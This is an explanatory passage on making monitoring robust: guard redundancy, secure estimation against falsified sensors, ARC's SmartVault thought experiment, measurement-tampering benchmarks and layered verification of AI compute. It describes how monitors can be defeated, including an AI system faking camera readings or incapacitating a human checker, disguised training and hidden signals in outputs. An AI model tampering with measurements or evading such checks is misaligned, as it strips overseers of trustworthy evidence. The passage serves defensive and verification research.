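Adding a guard may create a new way for the whole force to fail, because the guard could be working with the attackers. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being an insider, the chance of at least one insider is 4.9 percent with 5 guards and 18.2 percent with 20. Adding an AI monitor can also create a new way for the whole system to fail if the monitor needs privileged access, since anyone who takes control of the monitor gains that access.

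Social shirking, or diffusion of responsibility, occurs when people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. For example, three reviewers may each approve a suspicious log because they assume another has read it carefully. Overcompensation comes from overconfidence. A company with three monitors might feel safe enough to give its AI system permissions it would have refused with only one.

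### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are unlike redundant machine parts because they affect one another's performance. He added reasons for concern, such as longer shifts and hurried background checks when a facility expands its guard force quickly. But he argued that Sagan had only given a warning, because whether another guard helps depends on how strong these effects are, and nobody had published measurements of them.

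In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn considered other assumptions. If each of n guards has a chance e of stopping an attack and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This gives the following results:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of their effectiveness | Each loses 5% of their effectiveness |
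|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, protection begins to fall with the third guard and disappears with the sixth. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value, protection peaks at five guards and then falls slowly. With a 5 percent reduction, protection rises to nearly 100 percent.

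Guards might also become more effective in a larger group. Bunn cites interviews in which some guards said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned. In another model, a lone guard has a 10 percent chance of success, and each guard's chance grows by a fifth with every guard added, up to about ten. In a group of nine, each guard has a 43 percent chance of success, and the group's chance is above 99 percent.

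Bunn responds to the insider problem by arguing that a larger guard force can require two people to be present for every critical task and can better survive a betrayal. If one of five guards joins three attackers, four guards face four attackers, but if one of 20 does, 19 guards face four.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argued that redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security and that a risk assessment would be a better guide. The computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show how such a failure would work, but measuring the strength of the effects in a real guard force still requires observation. At an event recorded in *Insider Threats* (2017), from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan said that his exchange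 with Bunn had made both of them realize how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

### When another monitor helps

Sagan's concern about insiders applies most strongly when one added person or device can defeat the whole system. An AI monitor that can change the logs every other monitor uses is a serious risk, however accurate it is. Bunn's reply is stronger when an attacker would have to compromise several monitors at once. A power meter that can only send readings to the verifier gives an intruder much less to exploit.

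A second power meter will not make the first less accurate, but it may make the staff less careful. To make it harder for reviewers to rely on each other, the verifier could have them record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. Their errors would still not be independent, since they might find the same cases difficult.

Bunn recommended using mock attacks, designed by people outside the guard force, to measure the effect of adding guards. A verifier could likewise stage violations for groups of one, two and three reviewers and compare how many each group catches. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be unusually alert, which was also a limitation of the nuclear exercises. Overcompensation is even harder to test this way because it changes how much risk the operator takes once the monitors are in place. The verifier would have to watch whether the AI system receives more permissions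 or less supervision after each new monitor is added.

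## Tampering: when all sensors agree and are wrong

When ice blocked the probes on Air France 447, the airspeed readings became inconsistent, so the computers could detect a fault. But an operator that falsifies sensor readings can make them agree, and a verifier who waits for a disagreement may never see one. Protection then depends on how many sensors the operator can control and whether there is any evidence it cannot alter.

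### Why failure statistics do not apply

Suppose three power meters each give wrong readings 1 percent of the time, independently of one another. Two or more will be wrong at once about 0.03 percent of the time, or about 2.6 hours a year. An operator that controls two of the meters can choose those hours to match a hidden job and leave the meters accurate for the rest of the year. It can also make all the false readings too low, whereas random errors partly cancel when the verifier averages several meters.

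The 1 percent figure measures how often meters go wrong without tampering, which has no bearing on when an operator will falsify their readings. A common-cause fraction calculated from accidental failures has the same limitation.

Control engineers usually treat errors either as random, with known probabilities, or as disturbances that stay below a known size. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, argue that neither assumption is justified for an attacker. In their model, a falsified sensor can give any readings, and only the number of falsified sensors, q, is limited. Falsifying the link between a sensor and the verifier counts as falsifying the sensor. They also assume the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which is realistic if gaining control takes much longer than estimating the state.

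### The limit on falsified sensors

The main theorem of secure state estimation extends the test for observability. If an attacker may have falsified up to q sensors, the verifier can always recover the state only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient when its model has no noise. Fawzi and colleagues express the condition differently, requiring that any two different states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

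The number is 2q rather than q because the verifier does not know which sensors are false. Suppose that only 2q sensors read differently in state A than in state B. If half of them give the readings for A and the other half give the readings for B, either the state is A and the attacker falsified the second half, or the state is B and the attacker falsified the first. Each explanation requires only q falsified sensors, so the verifier has no way to calculate which is correct.

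This tie is impossible if more than 2q sensors can distinguish the states. At most q of those sensors are falsified, so the readings from more than q intact sensors contradict the wrong state. The wrong state could fit all the readings only if more than q sensors were falsified, which is more than the attacker can falsify.

### Why two falsified sensors require five

The cart in the earlier example starts 40 meters from a marker and moves away at 3 meters per second. It now has five position sensors, each enough alone, and an attacker may have falsified two of them. The system meets the condition because removing any four sensors still leaves one.

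Suppose the two false sensors read 100, 103 and 106 meters while the accurate ones read 40, 43 and 46. The table compares this case with a cart that has only four sensors.

| Number of sensors | Sensors reading 40, 43, 46 | Sensors reading 100, 103, 106 | Falsified if the cart started at 40 | Falsified if the cart started at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Four | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

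With five sensors, a start at 100 meters would require three falsified sensors, so the verifier can rule it out. With four, each starting point would require two falsified sensors, so the verifier can see that something is wrong but cannot tell which pair is correct. Waiting does not help, because both pairs can continue to show a cart moving at 3 meters per second.

The number of falsified sensors a verifier can tolerate is always less than half of the total, so at most one of three or four, or two of five or six. If an attacker controls half or more, several states can fit the same readings, according to *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014). Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this maximum, but systems whose sensors each measure only part of the state may not. If the cart has three position sensors and two speedometers,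 only the position sensors contain information about where it started, so the verifier can tolerate only one falsified sensor out of the five.

The method of combining readings also matters. The average of the five starting positions is 64 meters, which is wrong, but the median is 40. The best general method is to find the smallest set of sensors whose falsification would explain all the readings. This search can be very slow because the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added sensor. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimizes the total size of the mismatches instead of the number of mismatched sensors. It gives the median for repeated measurements of a single quantity, but it sometimes tolerates fewer falsified sensors than the slow search.

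All of this depends on the verifier's assumption about q. If the attacker falsifies three of the five position sensors, a verifier who allows for only two will accept the false position and conclude that the two untampered sensors are the falsified ones. If the attacker falsifies all five, their readings can agree perfectly.

The verifier cannot learn q from the readings, so it has to work out which sensors and data links the operator could reach. A shared component lets the operator reach more sensors than it appears. If three of five meters send their data through one recorder, an operator who controls the recorder controls a majority of the readings.

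### False readings that pass every check

A verifier can also compare sensors that measure different but related quantities. Suppose a data center has two server halls, one using 60 kilowatts and the other 40. Ignoring losses, a meter on the main supply should read 100 kilowatts, the sum of the two hall meters.

If someone makes the main meter read 80, the totals no longer match. The verifier knows that at least one meter is wrong but not which one, because an error in any of the three could explain the mismatch. This agrees with the theorem, because removing two of the three meters leaves only one reading, which is not enough to determine two unknown loads.

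If the three meters read 80, 40 and 40, the totals match again. Accurate meters would give the same readings if the first hall used 40 kilowatts. The check therefore shows only that the readings fit a possible state of the data center, which may not be the actual one.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale. Power grid operators combine meter readings with a model of the grid to estimate its state, and use the same model to identify bad measurements. The paper showed that an attacker could use the grid's configuration to introduce arbitrary errors into some of the estimates without being detected, because the false readings would fit the model. This was possible even though some detection techniques could handle several interacting bad measurements and had therefore seemed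 able to stop an attacker.

Protecting some of the meters would solve this problem, but a better check on the same readings would not. The protected sensors have to make the system observable on their own. In the data center, any two trustworthy meters are enough, because two readings determine both loads.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a thought experiment in which the AI system itself causes the false readings. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with equipment too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible plans. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

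When a video shows the diamond safely in place, the diamond may be there, or the plan may have replaced it with a fake or interfered with the camera. Many plans are too complicated for people to tell which happened by studying them.

Suppose the system finds 250 plans that lead to a good video. The diamond is safe in 50 of them and gone in the other 200. People who see only the video would rate all 250 equally, so a random choice among them would lose the diamond 80 percent of the time. The system selects plans only by how the result looks, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

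Suppose that a second camera would expose 150 of the bad plans. The risk falls to 50 percent, but both cameras show the diamond in all of the remaining 100 plans, so their agreement doesn't help us tell the 50 good plans from the 50 bad ones. More cameras could expose more of the bad plans, but there may always be some that no camera would expose.

Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but argue against relying on them, because a sufficiently capable system may find plans that defeat them all, and nobody can know in advance how many would be enough. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They treat a person sent to look as another sensor. In the worst case, the system could incapacitate that person and write the report itself.

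### Asking the model about its sensors

ARC proposes instead to use information the AI system already has. To predict that a camera someone has tampered with will show a diamond, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The report calls this *latent knowledge*, and the problem is to train a second part of the system, the *reporter*, to reveal it.

The obvious method, training the reporter on simple cases in which people know what happened, may not make it answer correctly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would give the same answers in the simple cases. The "direct translator" reports what the prediction system has inferred, while the "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people cannot label those cases correctly for training. If people mislabel some of the simple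 cases, training even favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

This is the same observability problem, with answers in place of sensor readings. ARC is looking for a training method that works however the prediction system operates internally. When it invited proposals, it described the problem as "currently unsolved in the worst case", although the failures it had in mind might not occur in practice. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) still call it a key problem. They find that withheld information was too easy to extract from earlier test models for those models to show whether a method would work on a more capable one.

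### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment based on this idea. *Measurement tampering* occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a result look good without achieving it. The paper introduces four text datasets in which the measurements can all be positive even though the desired outcome did not occur. It calls such cases "fake positives", and cases in which the outcome did occur "real positives".

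Each detection method had a trusted set of easy examples, whose measurements were always correct, and a larger untrusted set, whose measurements might be wrong and for which it had no correct answers. In the version based on the SmartVault, the training data had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples. In the untrusted set, 40 percent were real positives and 10 percent were fake ones, so one in five examples whose measurements were all positive was fake.

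Each method's score is how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Another model, trained on the correct answers, served as an upper bound for comparison.

| Examples | Measurements | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vault | Three properties of the vault's contents | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple ones |
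| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Whether the company reached the target | Three methods beat the simple ones, but none came close to the ceiling |
| Revised texts | Three features of the revision | Whether the original text met a condition | Two methods beat the simple ones |
| Computer programs | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Whether the program is correct | The new methods did no better than simple ones |

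The method that worked best on the stories used disagreements between measurements. When some are positive and others negative, an attempt at tampering may have partly failed. The method trained a detector on the model's internal activity in these cases, then used it to look for similar activity when all the measurements were positive. Extra sensors can therefore help even if a system is able to fool them all, as long as some of its attempts fail and provide examples for training the detector.

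Roger and colleagues created the false measurements themselves rather than training an AI system to tamper. They described the vault examples as the least realistic of the four. The examples with texts and programs also lacked cases where a failed attempt left strong evidence. The results show that detection is possible in simple settings, but not how well it would work against a capable system that had learned to tamper.

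Later research has focused on *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for cases where a model produces a normal output through unusual internal activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applied this approach to language models. These methods also need a trusted set of normal examples, which someone could contaminate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that its detector got worse only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the behavior it was meant to find rose to 5 percent. A similar share of hidden training was enough to make Kimpson's current monitor miss one disguise, so the effect of contamination depends heavily on how a detector uses its trusted examples.

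### Sensors beyond the operator's reach

The theorem gives a strong reason to protect at least some sensors. If one trustworthy sensor can determine the state alone, it does not matter how many of the others give false readings. An off-chip power meter could be one of the protected sensors. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers could add such meters to existing data centers and physically secure them against tampering.

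This prevents the operator from changing the reading, but not from changing the quantity the sensor measures. Even with a perfect meter, an operator could hide work on an A100 by changing how much energy each operation uses.

A protected sensor may also measure only part of the system. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator could not touch the current probe, but the probe did not measure the current the chip drew through its slot in the computer. The verifier therefore has to check what the sensor measures as well as protect it.

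### Unannounced challenges

Unannounced checks reduce the operator's control over timing. In the SmartVault, a guard could remove the diamond without warning and see whether the camera shows an empty pedestal. If it still shows a diamond, the camera can't be trusted. If it shows an empty pedestal, the camera was working at that moment, but it might still be wrong at another time or if someone stole the diamond in a different way.

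Suppose a verifier inspects a data center on 30 randomly chosen days and always detects a violation if one is under way. If the operator breaks the rules on a tenth of all days, the chance that no inspection falls on a violation day is about 0.9³⁰, or 4 percent. If the operator breaks them on one day in a hundred, the chance is 74 percent. Random inspections are therefore much more likely to catch a long training run than a brief violation.

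These figures assume that the operator has no warning. If inspectors need two hours to get through the gate and the operator can stop the hidden work in one hour, the inspections may find nothing, no matter how many there are. An operator that can recognize a staged violation could also make its sensors accurate only while the test lasts. Staged violations therefore have to look like ordinary activity to everyone who could change the readings.

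In some proposed schemes, the verifier sends a chip a task and checks the response. Kimpson and colleagues point out that these tasks run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. A correct response shows that the hardware completed the task, but it doesn't rule out that the hardware was also doing other work.

### Physical limits

Some limits apply even to an operator who deceives every sensor. The bound on hidden compute uses two of these limits, energy and the chip's speed, but the energy limit is useful only if the meter is trustworthy. Without a trustworthy meter, the bound for an A100 that the operator declares idle rises from 0.26 to 2.

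Knowing a chip's maximum speed can still be useful when a rule concerns very large amounts of compute. A US executive order, no longer in force, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the A100's highest published speed, 624 trillion int8 operations per second, 1,000 chips would need about five years to reach that number, and false readings from power meters or logs cannot shorten that time.

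Physical limits also make training harder to conceal. The best method Kimpson and colleagues found for disguising training from a facility's power meter nearly doubled the compute needed. The extra computation would take more time or more chips, which might be easier to notice than the training itself.

The five-year estimate holds only if the chip count is right. An operator with 100,000 A100s instead of 1,000 could perform the same number of operations in about 19 days, so the verifier needs a reliable inventory and a way to look for undeclared data centers.

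## Checking AI compute with several kinds of evidence

No single instrument can both count the operator's chips reliably and produce evidence the operator cannot alter. Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence, three from technology and three from people. They designed the scheme for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it could miss smaller violations.

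They divide the verifier's job into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the operator really ran the work it declared.
2. Confirm that the declared work follows the rules.
3. Rule out other large jobs in data centers the verifier knows about.
4. Rule out undeclared data centers.

An operator has to defeat only one of these checks. Suppose a verifier would catch 95 percent of violations of the first three kinds but only 40 percent of hidden data centers. An operator that knew this would build a hidden data center, and better checks on its declared work would not raise its chance of getting caught.

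### The six layers

Baker and colleagues use *layer* to mean a set of similar methods that could complete all four tasks without the other layers.

| Layer | What it reads | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records that a chip keeps of its own work | The chip has no flaw or hidden function that the operator can exploit |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps cover the important connections, and the verifier can decrypt the data |
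| Analog sensors | Physical quantities such as power and temperature | The verifier can work out from them how much the chips computed |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff who choose to reveal a violation | Someone who knows about the violation is willing and able to report it |
| Interviews | Answers from staff to the verifier's questions | The people involved cannot all lie convincingly |
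| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Intelligence agencies can get past the operator's secrecy |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so a verifier could use them soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. The technical layers could be more precise once researchers solve the problems described below.

### Secure boot

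A chip with *secure boot* loads its basic control software at startup only if the software carries a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. The verifier could use this to ensure that every chip runs software that records its work. For each job, the software would sign a certificate stating which code and data produced the result.

An operator might try to withhold some certificates, so the chip could also keep a count that only goes up. If the count is 500 and the operator hands over 498 certificates, those for two jobs are missing.

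On-chip records give the clearest view of what a chip computed, but the operator has physical control of the chip, and a company the verifier distrusts may have designed or built it. On-chip security features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

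Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones most needed for treaties are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years before enough chips have them. Ansari also argues that the hardware does not have to resist all tampering if it reliably shows when someone has tampered with it. Inspectors can then check a random sample.

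### Trusted clusters and re-execution

A verifier that does not trust the operator's chips needs its own computers to check the operator's claims, but the operator will not send its models and data to a machine that could leak them. A *trusted cluster* addresses both concerns with a small group of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the machines in an inner room, so it knows that they perform the checks correctly. The operator controls the surrounding room and limits what information leaves, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail".

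The main check is *re-execution*, or repeating samples of the declared work. During training, developers regularly save *checkpoints*, which are snapshots of the model's parameters. The verifier picks random pairs of neighboring checkpoints, and the trusted cluster repeats the training between them. If the result matches the second checkpoint, the operator's account of that segment is probably true. For inference, the cluster regenerates the answers to a random sample of prompts.

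Suppose an operator declares a training run of 1,000 segments and has invented 50 of them. A sample of 60 segments has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one invented segment. The operator could instead join the first half of one genuine run to the second half of another. Only the segment at the join would be false, so a sample of 60 would have only a 6 percent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend quick tests on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the parameters.

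An operator could also work backward from a finished model and invent a training history for it. This is harder if the model has to start from parameters that the verifier knows are random and receive its training data in a random order. The verifier also has to check the declared program, because it could copy the finished parameters from a file disguised as training data. The researchers do not claim that these defenses are complete, and few experiments have tested them.

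A re-run may also differ slightly from the original even when the operator is honest, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. For inference, operators can avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic. For training, the verifier may have to accept differences within a small margin, and a cheating operator can try to stay within it.

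### Network taps

A network tap copies data on its way between machines. Taps on each chip's own connections would reveal the most, but chipmakers would have to redesign some of their most advanced components to fit them. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less data. Either kind could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the verifier would have to store a random sample or analyze the data immediately. The verifier would then have to show from this data that the chips ran only the declared work, and nobody has solved that problem.

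*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a whole data center instead. A device calculates a *hash* of the traffic, a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The verifier stores only the hashes and the operator keeps the data, which commits the operator to one record of the traffic without revealing it.

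A device at this point in the network is a risk to both sides, because the operator might hide messages in the outgoing traffic and the device might leak the operator's secrets to the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues want to avoid any processor that both sides must trust, because a hidden flaw in a chip is hard to rule out. They use *optical splitters*, simple glass components that divide the light in a fiber into two identical copies. A splitter runs no software, and each side can use its copy to check the other's equipment.

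The device works as follows:

1. A filter overwrites the parts of each message that the operator could choose freely, such as arbitrary connection numbers. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a signal.
2. Both sides supply the random numbers that the filter uses. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the operator chose 1011 and the verifier chose 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer it.
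3. A processor that the verifier relies on calculates hashes of the messages' contents and sends them to the verifier.
4. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on this last connection, so it can confirm that only hashes leave.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a trusted cluster, which repeats the work and checks that the hashes match. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

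A verifier could work out a very short text from its hash. A language model's output is made of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, typically drawn from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If a message were one token long, the verifier could hash every possible token and find the one that matches the hash it received. Each hash therefore has to cover more output, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest at least ten tokens.

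The device cannot detect work that stays inside the data center. It is meant to keep the operator from getting the results of hidden work out, and it fails if there is another way out, such as a radio transmitter. The filter also cannot remove signals hidden in a model's answers. Small variations in those answers can be innocent, and Cankaya and colleagues consider such variations by far the largest remaining leak. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

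### Compute accounting

*Compute accounting* compares the compute the declared work needed with the compute the chips could have provided. A verifier can count *chip-hours* fairly easily, for example with an electricity meter that shows when each server is on. Counting the operations a chip performed in an hour is much harder, because *utilization*, the chip's actual speed as a share of its peak speed, can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this problem.

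**Option A** assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. Then

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from their paper. An operator has 10,000 chips running for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The operator declares 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier assumes a utilization of 50 percent, which is common in training. The declared work should have taken

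1.5 × 10²⁵ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 8.33 million chip-hours

About 1.67 million chip-hours, or 17 percent, are unaccounted for. At the same utilization, they would be enough for 3 × 10²⁴ hidden operations. But the accounts would look the same if the operator were honest and its chips had averaged 42 percent utilization, because the declared work would then have needed all 10 million chip-hours.

The hidden amount could matter because, as Ansari notes, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An operator hiding work at this rate would reach that threshold in about 20 weeks.

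The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization:

| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours accounted for | Chip-hours unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 99% | 1% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 60% | 69% | 31% |

If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization and the operator secretly achieves 60 percent, the operator can hide 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the amount the verifier calculated. The verifier should therefore assume high utilization, but this makes honest operators look worse. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the highest utilization a particular job can achieve in practice and giving operators technical help to reach it.

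**Option B** estimates the number of operations from physical measurements, such as power. The hidden-compute bound for the A100 showed how uncertain such estimates can be. Even an exact count can exceed the number of operations a training job requires, because chips often repeat calculations when that is faster than storing the results and fetching them again. The forward pass is about a third of the computation in training, so a chip that repeats the whole forward pass performs about 4/3 as many operations as the job requires.

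Suppose measurements in the same example show exactly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared work explains all of them if the operator repeated every forward pass, but if it repeated none, 5 × 10²⁴ operations were hidden work. The verifier could limit how much repetition it accepts, but a strict limit would slow honest training. Option B suits inference better, because inference normally involves no such repetition.

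**Option C** checks whether a physical trace from each chip, such as its power use over time, looks like the declared work. The verifier counts the chip-hours that match. This is a more detailed version of the recognition methods tested in 2026. An operator might defeat it by finding a faster way to do the declared work that leaves the same trace.

Options A and C can support each other. If an operator finds a way to run its declared work faster than the verifier thinks possible, the new method may also change the chips' power pattern. But all three options rely on a correct declaration. An operator could claim to have run the same job twice, and re-execution would confirm the result both times, so the verifier also has to look for duplicates.

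Physically restricting the connections between chips could reduce how much inspectors have to prove through accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any of the operator's code.

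### Evidence from staff

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. If only 30 people knew, the chance would be 26 percent. The true chances could be much lower, because the same threat can keep everyone from reporting.

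Ordinary secure messaging may not protect staff whose employer watches their screens. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator regularly send all relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the operator could not tell who had reported something. Staff could also check the declarations about their own work and point out anything false. Limits on the questions would stop the verifier from collecting trade secrets during these visits.

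An operator can respond by involving only a few loyal, closely watched people in a violation. AI systems could make this easier as they take over more engineering work, because fewer people would need to know about the violation.

### Whether the layers are independent

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". The table below is an original analysis that tests this claim against their descriptions by showing which layers depend on each of five things. A tamper-evident enclosure is a case or seal that shows whether anyone has opened it.

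| Layer | Trusted cluster | Re-execution | Tamper-evident enclosure | Operator's staff speaking up | One state controlling chips and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Optional | No | Yes, on the chip or around it | No | Yes, through the chipmaker |
| Network taps | Likely | Partly | Yes | No | Partly, through access to the site |
| Analog sensors | Likely | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through access to the site |
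| Whistleblowers | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, through threats |
| Interviews | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, through threats |
| Intelligence | No | No | No | Partly | Partly, through counterintelligence |

Network taps and analog sensors measure different things, but they would probably send their data to the same trusted cluster and sit in similar enclosures. Someone who learned to open the enclosures without leaving a mark could defeat both. The pair would not satisfy the nuclear inspectors' rule that two devices must not share a way to fail. Whistleblower programs and interviews depend on the same staff, so an operator that keeps a secret from most employees weakens both.

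The technical layers share few causes of failure with the layers that rely on people, except when one state controls both. A company acting alone would have to defeat the sensors and also keep its staff quiet. A government could undermine both kinds of layer by ordering a chipmaker to add a hidden function, delaying inspectors at the gate and threatening anyone who talks.

Suppose each of the six layers misses half of all violations. If they fail independently, all six miss the same violation 1.6 percent of the time. If the taps and sensors always fail together, and so do the three layers that rely on people, the six layers amount to three independent ones, and the figure rises to 12.5 percent. If the six are independent except for a 10 percent chance that a state has compromised all of them, the figure is 11.4 percent.

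A good counterargument from Baker and colleagues is that an operator that wants to deceive the technical layers needs more people, including engineers who can alter chips or fake records, and any of them could talk. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. If beating the sensors makes a secret harder to keep, the two kinds of evidence could work better together than if they were independent, like Littlewood and Miller's methods that have difficulty with different cases. Nobody has measured this effect, which would be smaller for a state that already employs a few trusted experts.

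### Undeclared data centers

Instruments inside a data center cannot help a verifier who does not know the data center exists. Hidden data centers may be hard to detect, and operators may learn to divide one training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding these sites. Only a few companies make the chips, so a verifier can follow them from the factory.

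Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, install cameras and later return to check a random sample. If an operator has secretly moved 2 percent of its registered chips, a check of 150 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling works only for registered chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that smuggled chips may have no records, and that governments may stockpile chips before an agreement begins or keep them in military sites closed to inspectors.

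The verifier therefore also has to look for the buildings. It could use infrared images that show heat, suppliers' records, company accounts and news reports. Each clue is weak, because many innocent buildings would show it too. Its strength is its *likelihood ratio*, the share of hidden AI data centers that show the clue divided by the share of other sites that do. The following figures are invented to show how clues combine:

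| Clue | Hidden AI data centers | Other sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heat in infrared images | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| Large power connection | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Purchases of industrial cooling equipment | 80% | 16% | 5 |

If the clues are independent within each group of sites, their likelihood ratios multiply to 400. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sites are hidden AI data centers. The verifier would expect about 5 of the 10 to show all three clues, and about 13 of the other 9,990. A site with all three clues would then have a 29 percent chance of being a hidden data center, which would easily justify an inspection.

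But these clues have a shared cause, since any building that uses a lot of electricity tends to have a large power connection, give off heat and need cooling. Suppose that 60 percent of the innocent sites with strong heat also have a large power connection, and that 75 percent of those have bought cooling equipment. Then 3.6 percent of innocent sites, or about 360, show all three clues. If the corresponding figures for hidden data centers are both 90 percent, about 6 of the 10 show all three. The combined likelihood ratio is then 18 instead of 400, and a site with all three clues has a less than 2 percent chance of being a hidden AI data center.

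A clue with a different cause would help more than another sign of high power use. Suppose a supplier's employee reports a delivery of AI chips to the site. Suppose also that such reports exist for 40 percent of hidden data centers and 0.5 percent of other sites, whether or not the sites show the first three clues. Adding this report raises the chance that the site is a hidden data center from under 2 percent to 59 percent.

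Operators can also suppress clues. Building a data center underground or underwater may hide it from satellites, but it costs more and involves more people. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience with underwater data centers, so a verifier could offer whistleblower programs to their staff. When evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then moving to a focused investigation or, if necessary, a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips.

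### When states stop trusting the monitors

Barnett argues that monitoring can fail in two ways. Someone may find a way to subvert it, or states may stop relying on it because they think subversion is too likely. In the second case, an agreement could collapse even if nobody had cheated. A complying government could not easily restore confidence, because its genuine readings would look the same as successful forgeries.

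If both sides publish how their monitors work, outside experts can look for weaknesses, but so can an operator that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others secret. A secret check may deter cheating, but a third country cannot judge how reliable it is.

Barnett suggests two alternatives for states that lose trust in the monitors. The states could let each other see everything their chips run, which would expose the secrets that trusted clusters and hashes are meant to protect. As a last resort, they could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This would be much easier to verify than how a running chip is used, but it would end the economic benefits of using existing models. Barnett considers a failure of monitoring reversible because states can fall back on these measures. Losing track of the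 chips would be harder to reverse, because inspectors cannot confirm that a chip is off if they do not know where it is.

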